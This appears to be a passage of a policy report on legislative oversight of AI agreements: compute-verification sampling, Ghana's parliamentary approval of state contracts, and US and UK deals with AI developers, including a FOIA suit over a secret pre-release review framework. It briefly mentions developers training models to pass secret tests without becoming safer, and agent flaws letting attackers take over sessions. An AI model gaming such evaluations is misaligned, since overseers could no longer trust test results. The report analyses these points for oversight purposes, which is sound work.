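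| Model evaluations | Which tests the model took, and a summary | Detailed results on dangerous abilities | Test questions and methods of getting past safeguards | Details could help people misuse the model |
| Model weights | Nothing | Nothing | A digital fingerprint, with the weights staying at the developer's site | Anyone who copies the weights has the model |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that make it work. The evaluations row would apply only if the parties added a duty to test models, because the example agreement covers only the size of training runs.

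Even a national total can reveal the size of a single site. Suppose the published American total rises from 4.0 million chips to 4.1 million in the six months when one large data centre opens. Anyone can infer that the new site has about 100,000 chips. If the governments rounded to the nearest half million, both figures would be 4.0 million and the site's size would stay hidden. But rounding would also hide the 29,000 chips needed for a secret run, so the committee needs exact figures.

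An executive would have weak grounds for withholding the information in the committee's column. Chinese officials in the joint secretariat would already have the list of American sites, so a president could hardly refuse to show it to Congress on the ground that China might learn it. The remaining risk is a leak to another country or to a competitor. That risk justifies limiting access to a small committee and penalizing disclosure, but not withholding the information from every legislator.

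The size of the group also matters. After the Iran memorandum, Senator Chuck Schumer called for a classified briefing of the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders and heads of the intelligence committees, and for officials to brief all of Congress and inform the public (Al-Monitor, 2026). Eight busy politicians could learn that a dispute exists, but they would struggle to judge one about chip utilisation. A committee would need permanent staff with technical training and clearance to read the inspectors' reports.

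Disclosure rules are hardest to apply to compliance findings. The United States raised a suspected breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia in 2013 but did not accuse Russia publicly until July 2014. The delay gave diplomats time to seek an explanation, but it also kept voters from knowing about the problem. A fixed deadline would limit how long voters could be kept uninformed. For example, the committee could receive each ambiguous finding within days, and the governments could have six months to resolve it before they had to publish a summary.

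### Confirming a fact without showing the data

Inspectors could be shown less if they could confirm facts without reading the underlying records. The simplest way uses a digital fingerprint, a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can rebuild the file from the fingerprint. A data centre could give inspectors the fingerprint of each job record when the job ended and keep the record itself. If inspectors later asked for that record, they would notice if the operator gave them a different one.

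Suppose every record covers 1,000 chip-days. Ten sites, each with 100,000 chips, would produce 100,000 records in 100 days. A secret run at the example threshold needs 2.9 million chip-days, so at least 2,900 records, or 2.9%, would have to be false. If inspectors picked 100 records at random, the chance of missing every false one would be:

(1 − 0.029)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Inspectors would therefore have about a 95% chance of catching the run after checking one record in a thousand. They would not need to read those records themselves, because the trusted data centre that re-runs jobs could report only whether the results matched. If re-running exposed only half of the false records, inspectors would need to check twice as many, about 200, for the same chance. But checking records from declared sites would not reveal a run on chips that a government had never declared. To find such a run, inspectors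 would still depend on intelligence agencies and informants, whose evidence is usually secret.

Weapons scientists worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, when American and Russian experts wanted to confirm that a container held plutonium from a warhead without revealing the warhead's design. They developed the information barrier, a device that makes a detailed measurement inside a sealed box and shows only a green or red light. American scientists demonstrated one to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in 2000, but no arms treaty has used one. The device requires the warhead's owner to trust that the box leaks nothing and the inspector to trust that nobody has rigged the light.

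Daley wants AI monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore everything else. He accepts that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect that states will be able to evade the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress. The remaining work includes building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, and developing tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

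The verification methods closest to ready also make it hardest to limit what inspectors learn. An employee in an interview may reveal a trade secret along with a violation, and an inspector who counts chips also sees the building. An agreement that took effect in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on confidentiality rules like those for chemical weapons inspections, with sealed checks replacing some visits as the checks proved reliable.

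Legislators would also need a reason to trust a result that shows compliance. Baker and colleagues recommend open-source designs for some of the security hardware, which would let a parliament's own experts examine how a device works without seeing any laboratory's data. But a sealed check tests only what negotiators designed it to test. To judge whether 10²⁶ FLOP was still the right threshold, a committee would need evidence of what models trained with less compute could do.

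## Constitutions that require approval of contracts with companies

Most of the evidence about what a model can do belongs to the company that trained it, and a government can often get that evidence by contract. Treaty rules do not cover such contracts, however important. A few countries have therefore made separate rules for contracts between the state and companies, mostly after bad experiences with loans, oil and minerals.

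### Why a contract with a company is not a treaty

In April 1933 Iran signed an oil concession with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a British firm later renamed the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Diplomacy played an unusually large part in the agreement. After Iran cancelled an earlier concession in 1932, Britain took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations, where the two governments agreed that Iran and the company should negotiate a new one. Iran's parliament, the Majlis, ratified the new concession in May 1933.

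Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain sued. Iran had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction only for disputes about recent treaties or conventions. Britain therefore argued that Iran's 1933 contract with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the two governments. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the court rejected this argument by nine votes to five. It called the document "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to the contract, and neither government could claim anything from the other under it. The League of Nations' mediation did not change this, because Britain had only been protecting one of its companies.

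The vote in the Majlis did not make the contract a treaty either. Iran's constitution of 1906 required parliamentary approval for commercial concessions as well as for treaties, so a country can have both rules. Without a separate rule for contracts, a government that signs a contract with a company does not have to register it with the UN or put it through the treaty procedure.

If the US government put the example agreement's record-keeping duties into contracts with each American laboratory, the Senate would have no treaty to vote on, and China could not enforce the contracts. But if the US government also promised China that it would make those contracts, that promise could be a treaty.

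### Ghana's rule on international business

Article 181(5) of Ghana's 1992 constitution extends the rules on government loans to any "international business or economic transaction to which the Government is a party". Parliament must approve such a transaction by resolution before it takes effect. Peterson observes in *In Dispute lessons from the over ruling of Ghana's constitution* that the rule is unusual, because ministers and officials in most countries can sign large contracts with foreign investors in relative secrecy.

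After the 1966 coup, Ghanaians discovered how much their government had borrowed, and the commission that drafted Ghana's 1969 constitution proposed that parliament approve public loans. The 1992 constitution extended parliamentary approval to international business transactions, according to *Klomega (no.2) v. Attorney-general, Ghana Ports and Harbours Authority and others*, a legal commentary. Article 268 also requires Parliament to ratify any grant of a right to exploit minerals, water or other natural resources, whether the company is foreign or Ghanaian. Parliament can exempt a class of these grants by a two-thirds vote.

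Neither provision specifies a penalty, so the courts had to decide on one. In April 1998 Ghana's energy ministry agreed to buy electricity from a foreign company, Faroe Atlantic, without asking Parliament. The company sued for breach of contract that July and won damages in the High Court. In *Attorney-General v. Faroe Atlantic Co Ltd* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the contract was void without Parliament's approval, so the company was not entitled to damages.

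Approving the money for a project also does not count as approving the contracts made under it. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Ghana ruled that Parliament's approval of a loan protocol with Spain in August 2005 did not cover a later contract with the Spanish company Isofoton. The court revisited that decision in *Martin Alamisi Amidu vrs the Attorney Isofoton S. A Anane Agyei Forson* (2014). Likewise, a parliament that approved a budget for AI computing would not have approved every contract the government then signed.

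The approval requirement applies only when a contract begins. In *Ndebugre v Attorney General* (2016), the Supreme Court of Ghana considered agreements on natural resources, including one involving the Norwegian company Aker. It held that the executive can end such an agreement without Parliament's approval, even though Parliament ratified it. American presidents claim a similar power to end treaties.

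### How the court defined "international" and "major"

In 2007 Ghana needed electricity urgently and wanted a private investor to repair a power station on a barge. A businessman from Texas negotiated the deal. The contractor that signed it, Balkan Energy (Ghana) Limited, was a Ghanaian company 11 days old. An American citizen owned it through an American company and that company's British subsidiary. The attorney-general had advised on the basis that the contractor was Ghanaian, according to I-CAN Ghana, which published an account by the investors' lawyer. Nobody asked Parliament to approve the contract.

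The barge did not start working on time, and the investors took Ghana to arbitration in The Hague. Ghana then argued that its own contract was void. In the Supreme Court of Ghana's *The Attorney General vrs. Balkan Energy Ghana Ltd* (2012), the judges agreed that the contract needed approval and chose "substance over form". A transaction is international if either of these is true:

- The business itself has a significant foreign element.
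- The other party is foreign or lives abroad or, if it is a company, people outside Ghana manage and control it.

The investors' lawyers replied that a test this broad would make Parliament vote on a plane ticket for the president, or on paper and cars imported by a local shop. In response, the court read the word "major" into the constitution, so that only major transactions need approval. It also excluded ordinary commerce, such as shipping contracts and letters of credit, and held that an arbitration clause is not in itself a business transaction.

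The court did not set a figure for "major" and asked Parliament to define the term by statute. Until then, judges should give great weight to a certificate from the attorney-general stating whether a deal is major, if it was issued before any dispute arose. This helps companies that want certainty before they invest, but it also gives the executive strong influence over which of its own contracts Parliament sees. Parliament had still not legislated when the commentary on *Klomega* was published.

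### Getting the money back

If a contract is void but the company has already done the work, a court must decide who bears the loss. Ghana faced this question over stadiums for the 2008 African Cup of Nations. In February 2006 a minister let Waterville, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, start clearing the sites. In April the two sides signed contracts that were to take effect only after the cabinet and Parliament had approved them. In August the government ended the contracts because the cabinet had not approved them.

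Ghana still paid for the work. Its consultants certified the work Waterville had done, and the government paid about €22.4 million through the subcontractors who took over, though according to a report by the deputy attorney-general, only about €9 million of this reached Waterville. The company later claimed more, and they settled for a further €25 million.

Martin Amidu, who had argued the *Balkan* case as attorney-general, challenged the payments as a private citizen. Ghana's constitution lets any citizen ask the Supreme Court to enforce it, so he did not have to show a loss. In *Amidu v. Attorney-General & 2 Others (The Waterville Case)* (2013), the Supreme Court of Ghana ordered Waterville to return all the payments. Waterville had relied on restitution, the principle that someone who accepts a benefit should pay for it even if there is no valid contract. The court had allowed such a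 claim before, when a contract broke an ordinary statute. It refused this time because allowing the claim would let the government and its partners skip Parliament, do the work and settle the bill afterwards.

The businessman Alfred Woyome also collected money over the stadiums. He claimed 2% of the project's financing for raising the funds, according to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which later heard a complaint from him. The state filed no defence, so Woyome won by default in May 2010. He then received GH¢51.3 million under a settlement. In the *Waterville* judgment, the Supreme Court left his claim to the High Court. A year later it decided that this had been a mistake, because his claim depended on the same void contracts (Supreme Court of Ghana's *Martin Alamisi Amidu v. The Attorney General, Waterville Holdings (BVI) Ltd* (2014)). It ordered him to repay the money,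 Citi FM reported.

Recovering the money was much harder. Amidu calculated that Waterville owed about €47.4 million, the sum of both payments, according to Boakye-Yiadom. In September 2019 he went back to the Supreme Court because the state had still not enforced the order, according to MyJoyOnline's *Supreme Court directs Amidu to help Attorney General*.

The penalty can also be unfair. Only the government could ask Parliament for approval, yet the company lost its money when the government failed to ask. The lawyers in *Balkan* complained that Ghana could honour the contracts it liked and go to court to escape the others. A company can protect itself by refusing to start work until it has seen Parliament's resolution, which is reasonable to expect of a large foreign investor but less so of a small supplier.

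Foreign tribunals weaken the penalty further. The arbitrators in The Hague rejected Ghana's argument that they had no power to hear the Balkan dispute, according to Ghana Law Hub's *The Great Balkan Arbitration*. In April 2014 they awarded the company $7 million and GH¢7.5 million in restitution, compared with the $2 billion it had claimed (Graphic Online's *Ghana now in control of Osagyefo Barge as dispute ends in The Hague*). Ghana eventually paid nearly $13.7 million, according to Law360. Ten days after the Balkan award, another tribunal held in *Bankswitch Ghana Ltd (Ghana) v. Republic of Ghana* (2014) that Ghana could not use its own failure to seek approval to escape a contract. An AI developer with an arbitration clause would therefore risk less than Waterville did.

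### Contracts that state corporations sign

The Ghana Ports and Harbours Authority, a state corporation, had granted a 20-year concession for the container terminal at the port of Tema to a company backed by British, Danish and French interests. Felix Klomega, a Ghanaian citizen, asked the court to declare the deal void because Parliament had never approved it. The Supreme Court of Ghana refused in *Felix Klomega v. The Attorney-General, Ghana Ports and Harbours Authority* (2013), five weeks after the *Waterville* judgment. It held that "government" in Article 181(5) normally means central government and excludes state corporations that run their own affairs, unless central government uses the corporation as its alter ego.

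The court feared that the details of commercial deals would overwhelm Parliament, and thought that boards and ministries could supervise the deals. The commentary *Klomega (no.2) v. Attorney-general, Ghana Ports and Harbours Authority and others* objects that ministers cannot replace Parliament as a check on the executive. The president appoints the authority's board and can give it directions, and the state budget provides part of the authority's money. This criticism is persuasive, because the court had already prevented overload in *Balkan* by limiting the rule to major deals, and a 20-year concession for a national port would surely be one.

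### Kenya, and contracts that become laws

Kenya avoided some of these problems by having its parliament define the contracts that need a vote. Article 71 of the 2010 constitution requires Parliament to ratify grants of rights to exploit natural resources and to list the relevant classes by statute. Parliament did so in the Natural Resources (Classes of Transactions Subject to Ratification) Act of 2016. Kenya's Mining Act, from the same year, allows the minister to negotiate an individual mineral agreement only if the investment exceeds $500 million. A company can check a list or a dollar threshold before it signs, whereas in Ghana it may need a court ruling on what "major" means. Article 71 covers only natural resources, so a contract for computing services would not need ratification.

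Some countries go further and turn each oil contract into a law. Egypt's parliament does this for petroleum concessions. Azerbaijan did it in December 1994 for its contract with a group of foreign oil companies led by BP. The contract's text normally becomes public along with the law, and the contract can override earlier laws that conflict with it.

That last effect would be dangerous in an AI contract. Oil contracts often contain a stabilisation clause, in which the state promises either to keep the project's rules unchanged or to compensate the company if it changes them. If a parliament gave such a clause the force of law, a later safety rule on training runs could entitle the developer to damages. Legislators approving a long contract with an AI developer should therefore exclude safety and security laws from any such promise.

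### Publishing oil and mining contracts

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is a voluntary body in which governments, companies and campaign groups agree on disclosure rules for oil, gas and mining. More than 50 countries take part. Requirement 2.4 of its standard obliges them to publish every contract and licence granted, signed or amended since 1 January 2021. They must publish the full text, including annexes and amendments. The standard only encourages them to publish older contracts.

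EITI reviews whether each country complies and can suspend those that don't, but it has no power over the contracts themselves. More than half of its members had published at least some contracts by 2017, before the duty to publish them took effect. Practice is still uneven, and a country that has published a few contracts may be far from publishing all of them.

There is little sign that publishing contracts did companies much harm, though they used to argue that it would help their competitors and lead other governments to demand the same terms. When the American oil company Kosmos Energy sold shares to the public in 2011, it had to file its Ghanaian petroleum agreements under US securities rules, and it later won licences in other African countries. Competitors could often buy copies of supposedly secret contracts from commercial databases anyway. But the companies with most to lose from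 publication may have avoided the countries that required it, which would be hard to detect.

The evidence that publication improves terms is also suggestive at best. In 2005 Liberia's transitional government signed an iron ore contract with Mittal Steel. The campaign group Global Witness published a critical analysis of the contract in October 2006, and within months Liberia had negotiated better terms, including public ownership of a railway and port. The newly elected government had already begun reviewing the contracts it inherited, so it might have obtained these terms without the publicity.

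### Two imagined AI deals

Four elements of these rules could apply to AI: a size test, a foreign-party test, a penalty that makes unapproved contracts unenforceable, and model contracts that a parliament approves in advance. Suppose two countries have adopted Ghana's rule on international business.

In the first agreement, an American developer leases public land for 30 years to build a training centre with 100,000 chips. The government guarantees its electricity, about 130 megawatts, and lets it take cooling water from a river. In the second, which involves no payment, a domestic developer promises to give the government access to each new frontier model 30 days before release so that officials can test it.

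| Element | Foreign training centre | Early access from a domestic developer |
|---|---|---|
| Size test | Met, whether it measures money, land or electricity | Missed if it measures money |
| Foreign-party test | Met, even if the developer sets up a local company | Probably missed |
| Unenforceability | The developer could lose its investment | The government would lose its access |
| Model contract | Useful for standard terms on land and power | Useful because the same deal recurs with each model |

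The existing rules suit the training centre well. Under *Balkan*, contracting through a local subsidiary would not avoid the vote, and under a provision like Article 268, the right to take river water might also need ratification. The most obvious way to bypass Parliament would be for a state land company or electricity utility to sign the contract, as the port authority did at Tema. A rule for AI should therefore cover contracts by any body that the state owns or controls, and use the size test to keep the number of contracts manageable.

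The rule would barely apply to the early-access deal, although the government might learn more about a dangerous model from that deal than from any lease. A better size test would be based on the model. It could cover any contract about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the example agreement, and let parliament change that number. The foreign-party test should also be dropped. It makes sense for a country that fears foreign creditors and investors, but legislators in a country with its own frontier developers have at least as much reason to examine the government's dealings with them.

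If the early-access deal were void without parliament's approval, the developer would be released from its duties and officials would lose access to the model. A more suitable penalty would stop the developer from relying on whatever it got in return, such as a promise of government orders or protection from lawsuits, until parliament had voted. Officials could keep testing the model in the meantime.

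Because a parliament could not debate each new AI model within 30 days, it could instead approve a standard contract once. Kenya's Petroleum Act of 2019 includes such a contract for oil production, and Article 268 of Ghana's constitution lets Parliament exempt whole classes of agreement from approval. A standard contract for early access could specify who may test an AI model, for what purposes, and which results go to a committee of legislators. The government could then sign any agreement that followed the contract without another vote, and would need approval only for departures from it. How well this worked would depend largely on how parliament defined a departure, since a short side letter can change who sees the results.

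### Where the comparison with oil and minerals fails

Parliament's claim to a vote on an oil concession comes largely from the fact that the government is giving away part of a resource the state usually owns. A frontier model belongs to the company that trained it, and in an early-access deal the state receives access to it. The case for a vote on such a deal must therefore rest on other grounds, such as public safety or the favours the company may get in return.

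An oil field also lasts for decades and has a market price, so legislators can take six months over a contract and compare its royalty with those in other countries. An AI model may be out of date in less than six months, and access to it has no standard price.

Full publication is also riskier for AI contracts than for oil contracts, because details of how officials test a model could help people misuse it. EITI's rule that contracts be published in full, including annexes, would therefore go too far for some AI contracts. But publishing the main terms, including what each side gives and gets, is no more dangerous than publishing those of an oil contract.

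Finally, an AI developer is less tied to one country than an oil company, which cannot move its oil field. A developer that dislikes a parliamentary vote can build its next training centre in another country, if it can find the electricity and export rules let it take the chips there. Small countries competing for data centres may therefore be reluctant to adopt Ghana's rule. The United States and China have more freedom to adopt it, because most frontier developers already have their staff, customers and computing there.

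## Agreements between governments and AI companies

The United States and Britain have no rule like Ghana's, so their governments make agreements with AI developers without a vote in the legislature. Officials get much of their knowledge of frontier models through these agreements, and would need it to choose a treaty's compute threshold. Britain publishes its main agreements in full, but the US government has refused to disclose any part of the text under which it reviews new models before release.

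### What governments and companies have signed

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, summarised the agreements in its announcement but did not include their texts.

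More is public about the tests. The institute and its British counterpart published reports on an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model that December. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the center had found two security flaws in one of its AI agents. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within a business day. Outsiders can judge some of the testing from these accounts, but they cannot tell whether the center may publish a bad result without the developer's consent, or whether a developer may withdraw halfway through a test.

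The British government has published memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). They are short, non-binding texts about using AI in public services, investing in Britain and researching AI security. Ministers did not have to lay them before Parliament, because the treaty provisions of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 do not cover agreements with companies. The memoranda promise cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute but do not specify how early the institute will receive a model or what happens if the model fails a test. Developers are evidently willing to sign public agreements, but it is unclear whether they would accept publication of detailed testing terms.

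On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump posted the document on his Truth Social network, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of controls:

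- The company monitors its models during training and use, for example for dangerous biological or chemical abilities and for unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Unusually, both states and companies signed it. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Call and the White House accord. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury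 secretary took part in the meeting, but none of the three governments is listed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser, perhaps because its prime minister attended.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Developers promise to report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified outside experts test the models, and to have a way of shutting them down. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will warn each other of serious incidents and share non-sensitive test results in a standard format through a public repository.

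The repository could help legislators compare models from different companies. But its contents will largely depend on who decides which results are "sensitive." Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or penalties.

The table compares what is public about these agreements and about the unpublished American review framework.

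| Arrangement | Participants | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | One agency and individual developers | Their existence and some test results | The 2024 texts |
| UK memoranda | The government and individual developers | The full texts | Detailed terms for testing models |
| White House accord | The president and six companies | The full text | Audit reports, unless a company releases them |
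| Paris Call | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups | The full text and, once the repository exists, some test results | Results that the signatories consider sensitive |
| US review framework | Federal agencies and participating developers | A general description | The text, the list of participants and the legal basis |

### Would the accord pass the test for foreign investment?

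The US government already negotiates security agreements with companies when foreigners invest in American businesses. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can approve a risky deal on conditions, such as requiring a telecoms company to keep customers' data in the United States. Before accepting such an agreement, the committee must by law consider whether it will be effective and whether the government can verify compliance, monitor the agreement and enforce it.

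In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, a former deputy director at the committee, applies these criteria to the accord. The table compares the accord with a typical CFIUS agreement.

| Criterion | Typical CFIUS agreement | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Specific duties that deal with an identified risk | Sensible controls, but no safety standard and no duty to stop training |
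| Verifiable | Records and reports that the government can check | An outside auditor with no duty to report to the government |
| Monitorable | A responsible agency, and often an independent monitor | No responsible agency |
| Enforceable | Fines and, in serious cases, a reopened review of the deal | No penalties |

Verification is the test the accord comes closest to passing. A competent auditor with full access could establish whether a company's monitoring worked. But National Law Review notes that the accord sets no standards for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods and does not require companies to publish the reports. The company would normally choose and pay its own auditor, and Congress would have no right under the accord to see the auditor's findings.

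Martin's main complaint about effectiveness is the wording "we believe each company should implement" the controls. He writes that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove that a company has broken a promise in that form. He finds "will" only in the companies' promise to meet regularly to develop standards.

The signatories make one firmer statement near the end of the accord, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that advertised independent audits but never commissioned any might therefore face a claim for misleading customers under consumer protection law, or investors under securities law. The claim might fail, because courts often treat general statements of good intentions as too vague to mislead anyone. A successful claim would penalize the company for the false statement but would not make it hire an auditor.

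CFIUS can demand more because it can withhold approval of a deal. A buyer who rejects its conditions may lose the deal, and one who later breaks them can be fined. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent or promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data. The AI companies did not need permission for anything when they signed the accord. Martin argues that the accord does not change their commercial reasons to keep improving their models.

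It may be unfair to hold a one-page statement to a standard that Congress wrote for negotiated contracts. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute blog post, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies may define the scope of their own oversight. Both views are compatible with the text. The accord commits rival companies to the same basic structure, which Congress could later make compulsory, but on its own it fails the CFIUS test because no official is required to monitor it or able to enforce it.

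CFIUS agreements are mostly secret. The law exempts information that companies file with the committee from the Freedom of Information Act, but allows it to be shared with Congress under confidentiality rules. The public can therefore read the unenforceable accord, but usually not the CFIUS agreements, which the government can enforce. A legislature that had to choose would often learn more from an enforceable agreement that one of its committees could read in confidence than from a vague public one.

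### The unpublished review framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a voluntary system that would give the government access to certain advanced models before release. Mondaq attributes this policy change to models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves.

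According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, three agencies had to set up the classified tests: the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost a third of its staff under Trump.

On 4 August, administration officials briefed selected companies on the finished framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would learn the details. According to Semafor, officials also told the companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

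Journalists soon learned some of the contents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, an article for Fortune, reports these terms:

- The framework covers models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, if the developer does not release the weights. According to one source familiar with the briefing, it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
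- A developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the final version.
- The model stays in a secure environment that logs who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of their developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that were not at the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

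On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework. They ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accepted that national security or confidentiality might justify withholding some portions. But they argued that the public should see the standards, requirements, structure and operating details, and that Congress needed the whole text because it was considering its own rules.

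### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

No statute requires the government to publish an agreement with an American developer by a fixed date. International agreements do have a statutory publication deadline, which Lawfare could rely on in its suit over missing ones. Anyone who wanted the framework had to request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies.

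The advocacy group Protect Democracy made its request under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked for an index explaining anything the government withheld and an estimate of how much of each document it could not release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that took part in the framework, cited limited resources in its reply on 17 August, and Protect Democracy appealed the next day, according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

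On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued the cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Act does not cover the president's personal advisers, so Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) had to explain why it covered the cyber director's office. In a draft order for the judge to sign, the group proposed that the agencies finish their search by 15 September and hand over the records by 30 September (Protect Democracy, 2026).

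On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining a related government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming "trusted partners", and records of the legal authority for both programmes. Trusted partners are organisations that may use a covered model before its release.

The government answered on 30 October, when it withheld everything. It did so despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the entries:

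| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government said in its letter that it could not separate out any part of these records for release. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, and none has been reported since.

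This short list shows that officials were naming trusted partners by 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, so part of the arrangement was operating before the written rules were finished. The only record the government cited for its legal authority was a draft order, and the list includes no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. A voluntary programme may need little legal authority. But Congress would find it harder to check whether this one is truly voluntary if the government has no finished document setting out its legal basis, or has one that the request did not reach.

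### How strong are the exemptions?

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security reasons. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Judges usually defer to such claims, and press reports of the contents do not defeat them, because a leak is not an official disclosure. Exemption 1 is probably the government's best argument for withholding the framework itself.

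Some facts could weaken a claim that the framework is classified. In early September, TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quoted a White House spokesperson as saying that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The spokesperson may have meant only parts of the programme. But if the framework was unclassified when Protect Democracy requested it, officials would have had to follow stricter rules to classify it afterwards. A judge might also ask whether officials showed the text to company employees who lacked security clearances, which nobody outside the process knows.

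Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies tell the government about cyber threats and defences without the information becoming public. That law fits a developer's report of a software flaw much better than it fits seven pages of rules that the government wrote. The framework might contain some protected technical details, but that would justify redacting only those details.

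The claim under Exemption 4, for confidential business information, is stronger. According to the index, the government drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that this exemption can cover information that its owner usually keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A customer list easily fits that description. The exemption less clearly covers the government's decision about which customers to approve, since that decision did not come from the company.

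Exemption 5 protects certain internal communications, including legal advice and discussions before a decision. The exemption fits the draft order well. Whether it also covers the framework depends partly on whether the 31 July text was final. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished advice given before a decision from the "working law" that an agency applies, which the public may see. If officials are now reviewing models under the seven-page text, that text looks more like working law.

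The government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. A federal judge rejected a similar claim in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013) and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. President Obama had sent the directive well beyond his advisers so that agencies could carry it out, and the judge objected to the government keeping what amounted to secret law. The ruling does not bind other judges, and it would not help Protect Democracy obtain any passages that the government had properly classified.

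The government's decision to release nothing is the weakest part of its position. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In another case, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, agencies first withheld 36 documents completely and later released 8 in full and 28 in part. The framework may be more sensitive than those documents, but its page on deadlines or eligibility, for example, seems unlikely to reveal how the NSA tests a model.

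### The case for confidentiality

The arguments for keeping agreements with developers confidential are much better for some information than for the whole text.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for test questions. A developer who knew them could train a model to pass without making it safer, and a foreign government could learn which attacks most worried the United States. The June order addressed this by letting officials classify the process for deciding which models are covered. But applicants need to know the deadlines, who decides and what happens to a rejected model. Nuclear regulators publish their licensing procedures while keeping details of a plant's security confidential.

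Trade secrets are a second reason. The date on which a company submits a model could reveal its launch schedule, and customer lists are valuable to competitors. Publishing a general rule would reveal neither. A rival could not work out a launch date from a requirement to submit models 30 days before release. A government could also publish individual submissions once the model was on sale, when the date no longer mattered commercially.

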